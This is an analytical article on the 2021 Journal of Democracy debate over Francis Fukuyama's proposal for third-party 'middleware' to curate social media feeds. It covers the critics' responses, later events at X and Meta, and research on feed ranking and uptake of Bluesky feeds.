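# The 2021 Journal of Democracy Exchange on Francis Fukuyama's Middleware Proposal

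## What Fukuyama proposed and why

In April 2021 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama published an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy*, that proposed a way to reduce the power of Facebook, Google and Twitter (now X) over political debate. The platforms would still host people's posts, but software from outside companies would decide which posts a user sees and in what order, and each user would choose the company. Fukuyama and his colleagues at Stanford University called this software "middleware" because it sits between the platform and the user. In July the journal printed four responses and a reply from Fukuyama under the heading "The Future of Platform Power".

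The first response was *Quarantining Misinformation* (2021) by Robert Faris, senior researcher at Harvard's Shorenstein Center on Media, Politics and Public Policy, and Joan Donovan, the center's research director. They welcomed more user control but thought Fukuyama had defined the problem too narrowly. Next, in *Fixing the Business Model* (2021), Nathalie Maréchal, senior policy and partnerships manager at the watchdog group Ranking Digital Rights, blamed targeted advertising. In *Reining in Big Tech* (2021), Dipayan Ghosh, codirector of the Shorenstein Center's Digital Platforms and Democracy Project, and Ramesh Srinivasan, professor of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued for a wider package of privacy, transparency and competition rules. The last and friendliest response was *Making Middleware Work* (2021) by Daphne Keller, who directed Stanford's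 Program on Platform Regulation and had been associate general counsel at Google from 2009 to 2015. She called herself "very much a fan" but listed four problems that would have to be solved first. Fukuyama answered his critics in *Solving for a Moving Target* (2021).

### The setting

The proposal predates the essay. In January 2020 the Stanford Program on Democracy and the Internet convened a group of scholars to study the reach of the largest technology companies, according to its *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*. The project began with antitrust, but Fukuyama told a conference in October 2021 that competition law deals with economic harm and the group had come to think that the biggest problem was political power. Hendrix (2021) transcribed the conference in *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy*. The group published its report in November 2020, and an article in Foreign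 Affairs, *How to Save Democracy From Technology* (2021), brought the idea to a wider public. The group's brief also covered Amazon and Apple, but Fukuyama told the conference that he was talking only about Google, Facebook and Twitter, because they had become the main channels for political speech.

On 6 January 2021 supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. Twitter then suspended Trump's account, and other large companies took similar steps. Many people applauded the suspension, some complaining only that it came too late, while conservatives called it censorship. In the April essay, published in full in translation in *Journal of Democracy em Português* (2021), Fukuyama accepted the suspension as a short-term answer to the danger of violence, but he thought conservatives had raised a serious question about the companies' power to impose it.

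The charge of censorship fails as a matter of law because the First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains government and protects a private company's own choices about what to publish. Keller explained that Congress therefore cannot force platforms to take down many kinds of dangerous speech, including medical and political misinformation, or compel them to spread particular messages. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 separately shields platforms from certain kinds of civil liability. Twitter was thus within its rights, and it troubled Fukuyama that one company could lawfully silence a sitting president.

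### The argument from power

Fukuyama began by arguing that the owners of Facebook and Google could affect an election through their decisions in a way no older outlet could, because no newspaper reaches as many people. The *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* also choose what to print, but nobody thinks this threatens democracy. Twitter announced that it had suspended Trump, but most of the platforms' decisions are invisible, and they make thousands of smaller ones every day. The April essay treats take-downs as less important than curation, in which an algorithm picks a handful of posts out of an enormous number. Its designers built the algorithm to maximise revenue, and users cannot tell why a post reached them or what they missed.

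Fukuyama opened the essay by asking whether the platforms cause political conflict or merely reflect it, and wrote that the answer would be "key to finding the appropriate remedies." He never quite gave one, but his argument doesn't need it, since a company that can promote or bury a message before tens of millions of people has that power whether or not it started the conflict. The argument does require the power to be large enough to change election results, and Fukuyama cited no measurement of how many votes a change in ranking can move. He also granted that the platforms had not, so far, seen any interest in rigging elections on purpose, so his case rests on what they or a later owner could do.

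The second premise is therefore that "no democracy can rely on the good intentions of particular powerholders," in the English wording that Reisman (2021) quoted in *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media*. Fukuyama drew on James Madison and the twentieth-century philosopher John Rawls to support it. In *Federalist* No. 51, Madison argued that people who design a government must first enable it to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. His answer was to divide power, and to have so many different groups in society that an unjust majority would be unlikely to form. Rawls asked what rules people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in society they would occupy. Fukuyama used the idea a little loosely, to mean that fair rules should not depend on who they will apply to. For the platforms, the test is whether someone who approves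 of Twitter's powers under its then chief executive, Jack Dorsey, would still approve without knowing who would run the company.

The working group's 2020 report had made the same point by comparing the platforms' growing political power to "a loaded weapon sitting on the table in front of us" and asking whether it was safe to leave the gun there. The comparison does not appear in the April essay, but Keller brought it into the exchange by quoting the report. Fukuyama explained it in a December 2020 interview with ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, when activists were pressing the platforms to remove conspiracy theories and pro-Trump material. He said that someone who likes Dorsey's decisions today may find tomorrow that a conservative media empire has bought Twitter and started flagging things in the opposite direction. The comparison is an argument against leaving the outcome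 to whoever happens to control the platforms, and it does not accuse anyone of having already abused that power.

Madison and his contemporaries worried about the state. Fukuyama extended that worry to private companies, which never face an election. He claimed that only government regulation or competition among those who hold private power can keep it in check. Americans distrust the state and have usually preferred competition, and he cited the antitrust laws of 1890 and 1914 as products of that preference. Competition would require several firms to hold the power that one firm holds now. Fukuyama thought several Facebooks were unlikely. He found it more realistic for several companies to curate what appears on Facebook, which led him to propose middleware.

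### The four remedies he rejected

Fukuyama acknowledged that he did not know whether middleware would work. He supported it because the alternatives seemed worse, so his case depends heavily on how well he argued against them.

The obvious alternative was to break up Facebook and Google under antitrust law, as the US government had broken up the telephone company AT&T. Fukuyama expected the litigation to last years or even decades, as the cases against IBM and Microsoft had. He also expected network effects, which Keller defined as a service becoming more valuable to each user as more people use it, to reverse a break-up. Because people want to be where their friends are, one "baby Facebook" would soon attract the others' users and grow as large as the original company. He thought smaller antitrust measures, such as limits on buying start-ups, were achievable but would not reduce the platforms'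 control over political speech.

Fukuyama was less consistent about break-ups than the essay suggests. He told ProMarket that splitting Facebook and Google into twelve companies "would solve our problem" but was not an option. Around the same time, in *Francis Fukuyama's Proposal to Rein In Big Tech*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, he said that a break-up might do no good at all, because the pieces could grow back. Regrowth is the stronger objection, but it is a forecast. In both interviews he also gave a reason that better fits his general argument, which is that antitrust with political aims depends on trusting the enforcer. He cited the Trump administration's attempt to block AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, the owner of CNN, whose coverage the administration disliked.

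Fukuyama next considered government regulation of content. Germany already imposed heavy fines on companies that failed to remove illegal content within a day of a complaint. The United States had a precedent in the Fairness Doctrine, under which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required broadcasters to present opposing views on an issue. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1969. Republicans attacked it for years as biased against conservatives, the FCC dropped it in 1987, and Democrats failed to bring it back. Fukuyama concluded that the United States was now "far too polarized" to let any agency decide what counts as fair and balanced, though he allowed that some European democracies had enough consensus to regulate content.

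With data portability, users could take their data to a rival platform as they take a phone number to a new carrier. Fukuyama objected that the valuable data are the metadata, the record of everything a user has clicked on and liked, rather than the name and e-mail address the user typed in. It is unclear who owns this record, the platforms would fight to keep it, and it means little on another platform. In Hendrix's transcript, Fukuyama asks how anyone would translate a "like" on Twitter or Pinterest into a Facebook "like". He added that twenty years of work on portable medical records had not succeeded.

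Privacy law was the last of the four. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts companies from collecting data for one purpose and using them for another without consent. A bookseller, for example, could not use its customers' reading habits to sell them diapers unless they agreed. Fukuyama thought such rules hard to enforce, and the United States had no national equivalent. He also argued that because Google and Facebook had already gathered their data, limits on future collection would fall mainly on newcomers and might lock in the incumbents' lead. That is a fair objection to using privacy law to promote competition, but it doesn't address the claim, which Maréchal and others would make in July, that data collection drives the harm.

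### How middleware would work

Under Fukuyama's proposal, a student who opened a Facebook account would choose a curation service from a menu in the settings, much as she would choose a web browser. She might pick a filter run by a non-profit coalition of universities to vouch for the reliability of sources, which is one of Fukuyama's own examples. When she opened her feed, Facebook would send the posts available to her to that service through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software exchange data with a platform. The service would check the sources against its own standards. Depending on how it worked, it might move a well-sourced article up, attach a warning to a doubtful one, or remove a false one. A neighbour with the same friends but a different service would see a different feed, because Facebook's algorithm would no longer decide what both of them saw.

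In the April essay, users choose the universities' filter themselves. By October 2021, Fukuyama was imagining that universities would "mandate" it for students and faculty on their servers, which gives control to an institution instead of the individual. That may be sensible for academic research, but an employer or a church could presumably do the same.

It was an open question how much the middleware would take over from the platform, and Fukuyama described two extremes. In the strong or "heavy" version, the middleware replaces the platform's interface. Users never see Facebook's ranking, and Facebook becomes a "dumb pipe" that delivers raw material, much as a telephone company carries calls. In the light version, the platform still chooses and orders posts, and the middleware only adds labels, such as a note that a claim is in dispute. Twitter was already labelling some posts about the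 2020 election, but with middleware users could choose whose labels they saw. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) gives the working example of NewsGuard, a browser plug-in that scores the credibility of more than 6,000 news and information sources.

Fukuyama at first preferred something between the strong and light versions, a set of "knobs and dials" for users to turn. He expected the platforms to resist the strong version "tooth and nail", because it would undermine their entire business, and he feared that the light one would change too little. Luigi Zingales, the economist who co-hosts Capitalisn't, pressed him on the second point, arguing that a choice of labels would alter very little because most people online are lazy and will keep whatever setting they are given. Fukuyama answered by citing the antitrust case over Microsoft's default browser and the need for a law to open the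 platforms up. His answer explains how users might get a choice, but doesn't show that many would use it. The 2020 report took no position between the versions, and Fukuyama did not lean towards the light one until his July reply.

All of these versions need government help. Fukuyama thought that for a market in middleware to arise, regulators would have to make the platforms open their APIs and settle how the new companies earn money. This leaves his proposal open to some of his own objections, since a Congress too divided to regulate content may also be too divided to pass a middleware law, and the platforms can fight that law as well. He hoped the platforms would resist middleware less than a break-up, because moderation earned them so much anger. Dick Costolo, a former Twitter chief executive, had told the working group's opening panel that handing moderation decisions to somebody else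 would be "a godsend". Fukuyama agreed with ProMarket's interviewer that the scheme would take years. He thought there might be movement in two years and that something like middleware might begin to take shape in four. In the meantime, he said, the platforms' own rules would have to do.

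## Disinformation and who may limit it

Fukuyama was content to rely on the platforms' own rules until middleware arrived. Faris and Donovan wanted the platforms to do more in the meantime, because they thought he had defined the danger too narrowly. He worried that a platform's owner might sway an election, while they were concerned about users who were already deceiving and intimidating others. In a passage Fukuyama quoted in his reply, they accused him of dismissing the "bad actors" who manipulate political debate and use harassment and threats to keep historically marginalised people out of it.

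Donovan described some of the methods at a conference that the online publication Tech Policy Press held on 7 October 2021 with five of the exchange's seven authors. According to Hendrix's transcript, she said Facebook, YouTube and Twitter were so predictable that about a thousand people doing the same thing at once could make a topic trend. Activists did it in 2011 during the Egyptian uprising and Occupy Wall Street. Brands and then politicians copied them, and anyone without a crowd could buy fake accounts. She called the businesses that grew up around these tricks a "dark middleware world" and expected Fukuyama's plan to make them more permanent.

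The comparison is a little unfair, since those businesses work for people who want attention, while Fukuyama's filters would work for the reader. A filter that ignored trending topics would make the trick she described less effective. But manipulators would presumably study any filter that became popular, and a small company would have fewer people watching for them.

### Gatekeepers and librarians

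Free-speech arguments often rest on the notion of a marketplace of ideas, in which open debate lets good ideas drive out bad ones. Faris and Donovan wrote that the American marketplace was broken and that more speech had not been a remedy for bad speech. In January, Donovan (2021) had given an example in *Shhhh… Combating the Cacophony of Content with Librarians*. In a small Colombian town in 2014, a wave of people went to hospital after videos spread of girls having seizures, supposedly caused by a vaccine against human papillomavirus. Investigators traced the symptoms to fear of the vaccine. When Colombia's president said so at a press conference, residents became angrier and trusted the vaccine even less. This is a single case, but a good one against the assumption that a true statement from an official source will settle the matter.

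Her remedy was for social media companies to hire thousands of librarians to pick out reliable material in advance, so that the companies relied less on removing bad posts afterwards. The July essay suggested that the librarians, instead of working for those companies, "could form the core of a middleware industry", a phrase Reisman quoted. Faris and Donovan saw a case for gatekeepers but doubted that the platforms should fill that role, given how they earn money and how readily they bend to political pressure.

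At the conference, Donovan limited the idea to information that is "life and death", such as advice in a pandemic, and said that somebody's cousin on Facebook should be allowed to be wrong sometimes. Hendrix passed on an objection from the audience that librarians are already overworked and underpaid. Donovan answered that other scholars had also asked what search would look like if librarians organised it, but she did not say who would pay them.

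The two sides were closer than the exchange suggests. Faris and Donovan found the choice of outside filters attractive. Faris also liked the prospect of better attribution, because people now say "I saw it on Facebook" without knowing who thought the item worth showing them, whereas the provider of a named filter would have to answer for its choices. Faris and Donovan opposed cutting back the platforms' own moderation before anyone had found a better alternative, and they suggested limited experiments first. They also feared "fragmentation by design", in which the public no longer argues over the same material because each group has picked a different filter.

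### Fukuyama's answer

Fukuyama denied dismissing the threat of disinformation and harassment. He called them the central threat to American democracy, but said that political, economic and cultural forces drive them and that technology only contributes. He argued that freedom of speech covers statements that are untrue, scurrilous or hostile to democracy, as long as they do not actively incite violence or crime. He concluded that public policy cannot aim to eliminate toxic content, but can target how platforms spread some content much further than it would otherwise go and silence particular political voices.

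Fukuyama agreed that the marketplace of ideas had failed. He argued that it failed largely because the big platforms use their data about users to distort it, and that the remedy was to take away that power. Faris and Donovan saw the failure as a reason to want gatekeepers.

In the April essay, Fukuyama wrote that tens of millions of Americans believed Trump's claim to have won in 2020, and that they needed to be persuaded and could not simply be silenced. A few pages later, he compared extremist views to an infectious disease and proposed keeping the infected together, away from everyone else. These ideas are in tension, because people who mostly meet others who share their belief are hard to persuade. The comparison also works only if few people hold such views. Fukuyama himself estimated that perhaps a third of American voters thought the election fraudulent, and a filter made for that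 many people would hardly isolate them.

His reply rests on a legal premise and a moral one. The legal premise is that the First Amendment limits what Congress can do. As Keller pointed out, Congress cannot order platforms to take down lawful speech, which defeats many proposals from the left, and it cannot make them carry particular messages, which defeats many from the right. She regarded middleware as a way past both obstacles, since the government would not be choosing which speech prevails.

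At the conference, Keller said that a law requiring platforms to give some category of lawful speech less reach would face the same constitutional scrutiny as a law banning that speech, according to Hendrix's transcript of the first panel. This complicates Fukuyama's aim, because Congress can't directly restrict the amplification of conspiracy theories and could at most change who does the amplifying.

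Fukuyama wrote of the "illegitimacy of using either public or private power" against toxic speech. His claim about private power was a moral one, since Twitter was within its legal rights when it suspended Trump. He believed that a company answerable only to its shareholders should not decide who takes part in democratic debate. One can accept everything Keller wrote about the Constitution and still reject that belief, as Faris did. He told the conference that he was not ready to start from the premise that platforms must be neutral, and pointed out that public opinion and market pressure already influence how they moderate, though not very well.

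Fukuyama wrote that he had been "happy" to see Twitter and Facebook remove Trump after the attack on the Capitol. But he thought the companies' power to do so should trouble any supporter of liberal democracy, and he noted that it had troubled Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, and the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. His position is coherent, since one can welcome a result and distrust the means, but it leaves him relying on the platforms in an emergency to use a power he argues they should not have.

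### The argument in October

Faris imagined middleware being in place in the autumn of 2020, with some providers freely passing on claims that the election was stolen and that people had to resist. He asked whether anyone would be happier with the result. "For me, that would not be an improvement in the world," he said.

The strength of Faris's objection depends on the version of middleware. If the outside service replaces the platform's moderation, Faris is probably right that some services would have spread the claim unchecked. If it only adds labels, the platform's own rules stay in force, and middleware could hardly have made that autumn much better or worse. Fukuyama had moved towards labels by then. He had also conceded the main point earlier the same day, when he said that a provider devoted to amplifying everything Trump says would inevitably appear if middleware became profitable.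 He argued that such a provider would reach the people who chose it, whereas Facebook's ranking can push a conspiracy theory at everybody.

Donovan preferred having many more platforms, so that a manipulator would have to spend far more to reach the same public and no company could cut someone off from several major services at once. As evidence, she cited her own observation that when large platforms expel people such as the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones and the far-right streamer Nick Fuentes, their audiences do not follow them to smaller sites but "get cut in half almost instantaneously". She gave no figures.

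If she is right about the audiences, expulsion works, which counts against Fukuyama's view that trying to remove such material is not only wrong but futile. But it works because the expelling platform is so large. If there were many medium-sized platforms, Jones would lose less by being expelled from one. More platforms would also divide the public, which was her and Faris's complaint about middleware. Fukuyama's forecast that network effects would again produce a dominant platform applies here too.

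The sharpest exchange was over Trump's Twitter account. Fukuyama said that if Trump became the Republican candidate in 2024, he could not see how a private company could legitimately keep one of the two main contenders off Twitter. With middleware, he said, Twitter could let Trump back, and users could choose services that attached an immediate correction to his false statements. Maréchal disagreed, saying that no one has a right to a Twitter account and that the rule Trump broke, against inciting violence, was consistent with international human rights standards. She cited Nigeria, where Twitter had removed a post by the president under the same policies and had not backed down when the government blocked the whole service. She saw no point in rules that exempted the most powerful people.

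Fukuyama granted that the law allowed Twitter to ban Trump, and that Twitter could ban him again if he incited violence again. He and Maréchal still disagreed about what neutrality meant. Fukuyama meant neutrality between candidates in an election, while Maréchal meant treating Trump as Twitter would treat her or Fukuyama if they had posted the same things. Her position is stronger in this case, because Fukuyama himself excludes incitement from the speech he wants to protect, and Twitter's stated reason for the suspension was the risk of further incitement. His worry applies better to decisions that platforms make without announcing them.

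Keller asked what people who want large platforms to stay large are asking for. Some of it is uncontroversial, since one big company can probably remove images of child sexual abuse more reliably than a million small ones. But many people also want Facebook to suppress election and Covid disinformation because the government is not allowed to, and she thought they should admit that this means enforcing speech rules that no legislature passed and no court would uphold. Others can also pressure a company with that power into controlling speech for them. She gave the example of China, which had got Apple to remove the *New York Times* app from its Chinese store and an app that protesters used from its Hong Kong store. She understood why employees who work hard against hate speech would hate to see their efforts split among competing filters, but she sided with Fukuyama.

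Fukuyama supported her with a comparison from broadcasting. Many European countries have a public broadcaster trusted to tell the truth, such as the BBC in Britain or ARD in Germany. In Hungary and Poland, elected populists took over the public broadcaster, and the trust it had built up made it a more effective weapon. He thought Silvio Berlusconi had begun the practice in Italy and that Vladimir Putin had done much the same in Russia. These examples show that governments can capture a public broadcaster, although the BBC and ARD show that this is not inevitable. A government can also replace the head of a public broadcaster far more easily than the head of Facebook, so to capture a platform it would need the company to change owners or give in to it some other way.

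### Musk and Meta

In his July 2021 reply, Fukuyama asked readers who wanted the platforms to protect democracy to imagine Twitter owned by a media tycoon like Rupert Murdoch. Elon Musk bought it fifteen months later. According to *Freeing the Bird* (Silverman, 2025), a *Newsweek* extract from a book about Musk, he loosened Twitter's moderation and restored many banned accounts, including Trump's. The question that Fukuyama and Maréchal had argued over was decided by a new owner rather than by either of their principles.

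When Musk first proposed the purchase, Keller, in *Lawful but Awful*, again recommended middleware, this time over common-carriage rules, which would require a platform to carry everyone's messages, as a telephone company must. Fukuyama became more insistent. In July 2021 he had called middleware the most politically realistic way forward, and in March 2023 he titled a new article *Why Middleware Is the Only Solution to Platform Power*.

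After the 2024 election, Fukuyama declared that the danger his group had compared to a loaded gun had come about. In a *Persuasion* column, *Elon Musk and the Decline of Western Civilization*, he wrote that Musk had turned a slightly left-of-centre platform into a "MAGA megaphone" and that this, together with $250 million in donations, had done a lot to help Trump win. The prediction about ownership was plainly right. The claim about the election is harder to establish, and the best evidence supports only part of it.

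That evidence comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those switched to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who were not switched to hold Republican policy priorities, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable. Neither their party allegiance nor their feelings about the other party detectably changed.

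The experiment provides the kind of measurement that Fukuyama's argument lacked in 2021, although it covers opinions and not votes. It also does not show that Musk had biased the ranking, since it took place about a year before he endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues also cite earlier research that found the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016.

They also found that switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. This is awkward for middleware, because someone who left X's ranking for an outside filter would presumably still follow the same accounts.

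In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users, a change made without a new owner. The UnPopulist's *In the Age of Social Media* (2025) described Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as under pressure from the incoming administration. Fukuyama had said at the conference that getting Zuckerberg to agree to keep anti-vaccine claims off Facebook was no solution. His remark fits Meta's decision, but Keller's warning about points of control fits it even better.

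These events weaken Faris and Donovan's short-term case for asking the platforms to do more, but Faris's question about 2020 still stands. If middleware had existed, Facebook users could have kept the fact-checkers' labels whatever Zuckerberg decided, as long as somebody paid the fact-checkers. But the people who most distrusted fact-checkers would not have chosen them.

### Would chosen filters make echo chambers worse?

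Nobody in the exchange denied that middleware might reinforce filter bubbles, and Fukuyama agreed that it would. Faris expected conservative users to pick filters from Fox News, Breitbart or Infowars, much as they already picked their news, so that middleware would mirror and harden the divisions in the media. Keller, who felt she had given the problem too little time in her essay, said that the law can no more stop people from subscribing to an "all lies all the time channel" than it can choose their books or cable stations. The participants disagreed over how much this should count against the proposal, and in 2021 there was little evidence about how an outside filter would affect users.

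Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X without the company's help. Their paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in November 2025. A large language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. A post with at least four counted as antidemocratic or hostile.

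The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, and 1,256 completed the study. The study lasted ten days, and the feeds were left unchanged for the first three. In one trial, with 727 people, the extension pushed the hostile posts far down the feed for half the participants. In a second trial, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participants' politics. Each trial had a control group whose feeds kept their usual order.

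Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0, very cold, to 100, very warm. In the paper's first version, Piccardi and colleagues reported that people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The effects were about the same for both parties. The researchers equated a change of this size, after a week's treatment, with roughly three years of the rise in hostility between American partisans. However, both intervals come close to zero, and the final survey took place only a day after the experiment ended. The sample was limited to people who used X on a computer and already saw a fair amount of politics there.

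Both the warmer and colder groups matter to the dispute over middleware, because their results show that an outside filter can reduce hostility and that a partisan filter like the one Fukuyama expected can increase it. The experiment did not test which kind people would choose. The researchers designed both filters and assigned them randomly, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience. People choosing a filter themselves would know its purpose, and the angriest users might be the least likely to want the calming one. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) described user control as something the method might one day make possible.

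Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users what they wanted to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, they found that Twitter's ranking amplified angry posts attacking the other political side, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility but might also reinforce echo chambers. The researchers cautioned that each user had rated only twenty posts, which may not have included any civil ones from the other side.

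Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users in which posts that clashed with a person's stated values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. The team built an extension that ranks posts by those values instead, but lead researcher Ziv Epstein warned that it could echo the user's own tastes. So Faris and Fukuyama may both have been right, because people who choose how their feeds are ranked may get calmer feeds with less disagreement.

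Faris's fear of echo chambers assumes that users would choose their own middleware. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 76 per cent of participants had been using X's algorithmic feed, which is the default, although the platform also offered a chronological one. Some of them no doubt preferred the algorithmic feed. But if most people also kept the default when offered middleware, few would end up in echo chambers, and the platform would keep most of the power that Fukuyama wanted to take from it.

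## The business model

Platforms choose default feeds that help them sell advertising, and Maréchal thought Fukuyama should have started with advertising. According to Reisman's summary of her essay, she complained that he dealt only with what users post and ignored how platforms vet and target advertisements. She wanted to focus on advertising instead, and predicted that if platforms handle it correctly, "the rest will follow".

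At the October conference, Maréchal traced targeted advertising to three ideas. "Surveillance capitalism", a term from the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, means collecting data about how people behave and renting out the ability to influence them. "Chicago School neoliberalism" is the belief that free markets make society's decisions best, and Maréchal saw it in the automated exchanges that sell advertising space. "Technosolutionism" is the wish to solve social problems with technology. Her example was Facebook's habit of rejecting any solution that would not work at enormous scale.

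Middleware relies on the second and third ideas because it would create a market in software to solve a political problem. Maréchal's main complaint was that middleware "merely displaces the perverse incentives" of the first idea. A platform funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay, so it promotes whatever keeps them there. The finding by Milli and colleagues that Twitter's ranking amplified angry political posts fits this account, but it doesn't show that advertising was the reason, since a company funded by subscriptions also wants its customers to come back.

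Her main remedy was a privacy law requiring "data minimisation", under which companies could collect only the data they need to provide a service. Advertisers would then have to go back to contextual advertising, which matches advertisements to the page rather than the reader, for example by placing an advertisement for boots in an article about hiking. She also wanted platforms to bear more legal liability for the content and targeting of the advertisements they carry, and to separate earning money from editorial decisions, as traditional news organisations try to do.

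These measures would remove much of the reason to spy on users, but platforms would still have a reason to keep them scrolling, because they can charge by the view for contextual advertisements too. Maréchal herself called privacy law "no panacea". In October she added three more elements to her account of Facebook's business: the outsized power of its founder and early employees, its readiness to bend its content rules to please governments, and a professed mission of connecting the world that is separate from how it makes money. A change in advertising seems unlikely to weaken the founder or make the company less eager to please governments.

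### Who would pay

Maréchal saw no good way to fund middleware companies. Fukuyama had proposed giving them a share of the platforms' advertising revenue, but she thought this would keep rewarding engagement. Governments or foundations could pay instead, but the services would then reflect their funders' priorities. She doubted that users would pay for the services.

Whether her first objection holds depends on how the companies receive their share. In an invented example, two middleware companies have 100,000 subscribers each, and every subscriber sees 300 advertisements a month. One company gets a fifth of a cent for every advertisement viewed, and the other gets a flat 60 cents a month per subscriber, so both earn $60,000 a month. If either company moved angry posts up the feed, 5 per cent of its subscribers would leave in annoyance, but the rest would spend longer on the feed and see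 360 advertisements a month. The first company's monthly income would rise to $68,400, and the second's would fall to $57,000.

Maréchal is right about payment per view, but a flat fee would remove much of the incentive she feared. Some would remain, because a company paid a flat fee would still want angry posts if they kept subscribers from leaving. Somebody would also have to set the fee and decide which companies qualify, and whether those include the pro-Trump service Fukuyama expected. He told the conference that his working group had recommended a specialised digital agency because existing regulators lacked the technical knowledge. Giving such an agency control over the companies' income would bring back some of the political danger he saw in letting government regulate content.

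The objection about public and foundation money also applies to the universities' filter, since Fukuyama imagined the universities paying for it. People who chose that filter would at least know who was behind it and could switch to another, but students and faculty could not switch if their university required them to use it, as he suggested in October. Government money would be more troubling, because officials could favour filters whose politics they liked.

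Reisman suggested at the conference that users should receive part of the advertising revenue, since advertisers want their attention and data. A share would go to the filtering service that acts for users, which would also let them say which advertisements they were willing to see. This would give the service a reason to please users, but both would still earn more by selling more of users' attention.

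Fukuyama admitted that he had not solved the problem. He asked why middleware did not already exist if people wanted it so much, and answered that nobody had an economic incentive to provide it. He was not sure that even NewsGuard would survive in the long run.

### Ghosh and Srinivasan's wider package

Ghosh and Srinivasan also blamed the business model, but put more weight on the power it gives a company over its customers. In their account, a platform collects data almost without limit, builds a detailed profile of each person and uses it to manipulate what that person sees. Outsourcing content moderation would not stop the data collection or profiling.

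They therefore wanted privacy rights, algorithmic transparency and competition policy together. They considered privacy the most urgent, and wanted a legal foundation for users to own and control their personal data. Combining the three makes sense because a right over personal data is of little use unless people can find out what a company does with their data and have another service to switch to.

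Ghosh and Srinivasan also argued that the dominant platforms are natural monopolies, meaning that one firm can serve the market more cheaply or better than several, and that governments should regulate them as utilities. This view is hard to reconcile with competition policy unless firms compete in services that run on top of the platform, such as middleware. Keller compared middleware to the rules that made telephone companies open their networks to rivals, and Fukuyama, in arguing against a break-up, assumed that one platform would end up dominant again.

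The comparison with utilities is also hard to apply in practice, because regulators often limit what a water or electricity company may charge, and Facebook charges most users nothing. A regulator would have to limit something else, such as the data Facebook takes or the number of advertisements it shows.

### Fukuyama's reply

Fukuyama agreed that the platforms abuse their users' privacy and use data gathered in one market to conquer others. He called a national privacy law "highly desirable in itself" but thought Maréchal was solving a problem "a bit orthogonal" to his, because limits on data would not clearly reduce a platform's power to amplify or suppress political messages. He repeated his April warning that such limits might entrench Facebook and Google. He wrote that middleware would probably need a law forcing the platforms to share their advertising revenue.

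He is right that the two problems differ. If Facebook sold only contextual advertisements, it would still rank posts for a vast public and could still suspend a candidate. But in the same reply he blames the failure of the marketplace of ideas on the platforms' use of personal data to distort it. If so, a law restricting that data would weaken the power he worried about. His warning about entrenchment also applies most strongly to a law that limits only future collection. A law that restricted the use of existing data, or made companies delete it, would hit Facebook and Google hardest.

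Fukuyama's reply to Maréchal on incentives was weaker still. A compulsory share of platform revenue would fund the middleware companies, but she had objected to what they would have to do to earn it. It would also give middleware companies a reason to oppose her reforms, since a privacy law that cut the platforms' advertising revenue would cut their income too. Fukuyama could have answered that competition would help, because users who disliked a feed could change the filter without leaving their friends behind. That hope is reasonable, but it relies on the faith in markets that Maréchal had criticised.

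By October she had softened, telling the conference that she was not convinced middleware would be one of the main remedies but was open to persuasion, and that it was probably a good idea anyway. "So, let's try, right?" she said, according to Hendrix's transcript. Colleagues in Europe, particularly at the Panoptykon Foundation, had told her that outside recommendation services carry many risks without privacy protection but look more useful where the GDPR already provides it. On this view, a privacy law comes first and makes middleware safer, so the two sides need not have treated their remedies as rivals.

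### Bluesky's unpaid middleware

Fukuyama had cited Bluesky, a project of Twitter's Jack Dorsey, as a precedent for his proposal. Bluesky became a separate social network. Since 2023, anyone has been able to build a feed there with its own rules for choosing posts and offer it to other users. Outsiders can also label posts and share moderation lists.

In *Stuck in the middleware with you*, Hallinan, Rothenstein and John (2025) studied the uptake of feeds, labels, moderation lists and "starter packs", which recommend accounts to newcomers. They found many people willing to provide these services, especially for online subcultures and left-leaning users, but very little demand for them.

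*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) covers 88,302 Bluesky feeds by 41,955 creators, using data collected from January 2026 onwards. Bluesky does not reveal who has viewed or pinned a feed, so the study counts everyone who had liked it as a subscriber. About 44 per cent of the feeds had no subscribers. Among the rest, the median feed had three, and only 121 had more than 1,000.

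All the feeds together had about 1.3 million likes on a network with nearly 32 million active accounts, so at most about 4 per cent of accounts had liked one. Far more people probably use feeds than like them. One creator told the researchers that a feed had to serve a million people at once during major events, but no feed in the data had more than about 51,000 likes. Seven creators said that Bluesky should do more to help people find feeds, and one complained that newcomers have no idea feeds exist. Poor publicity, as well as lack of interest, may therefore explain some of the low uptake.

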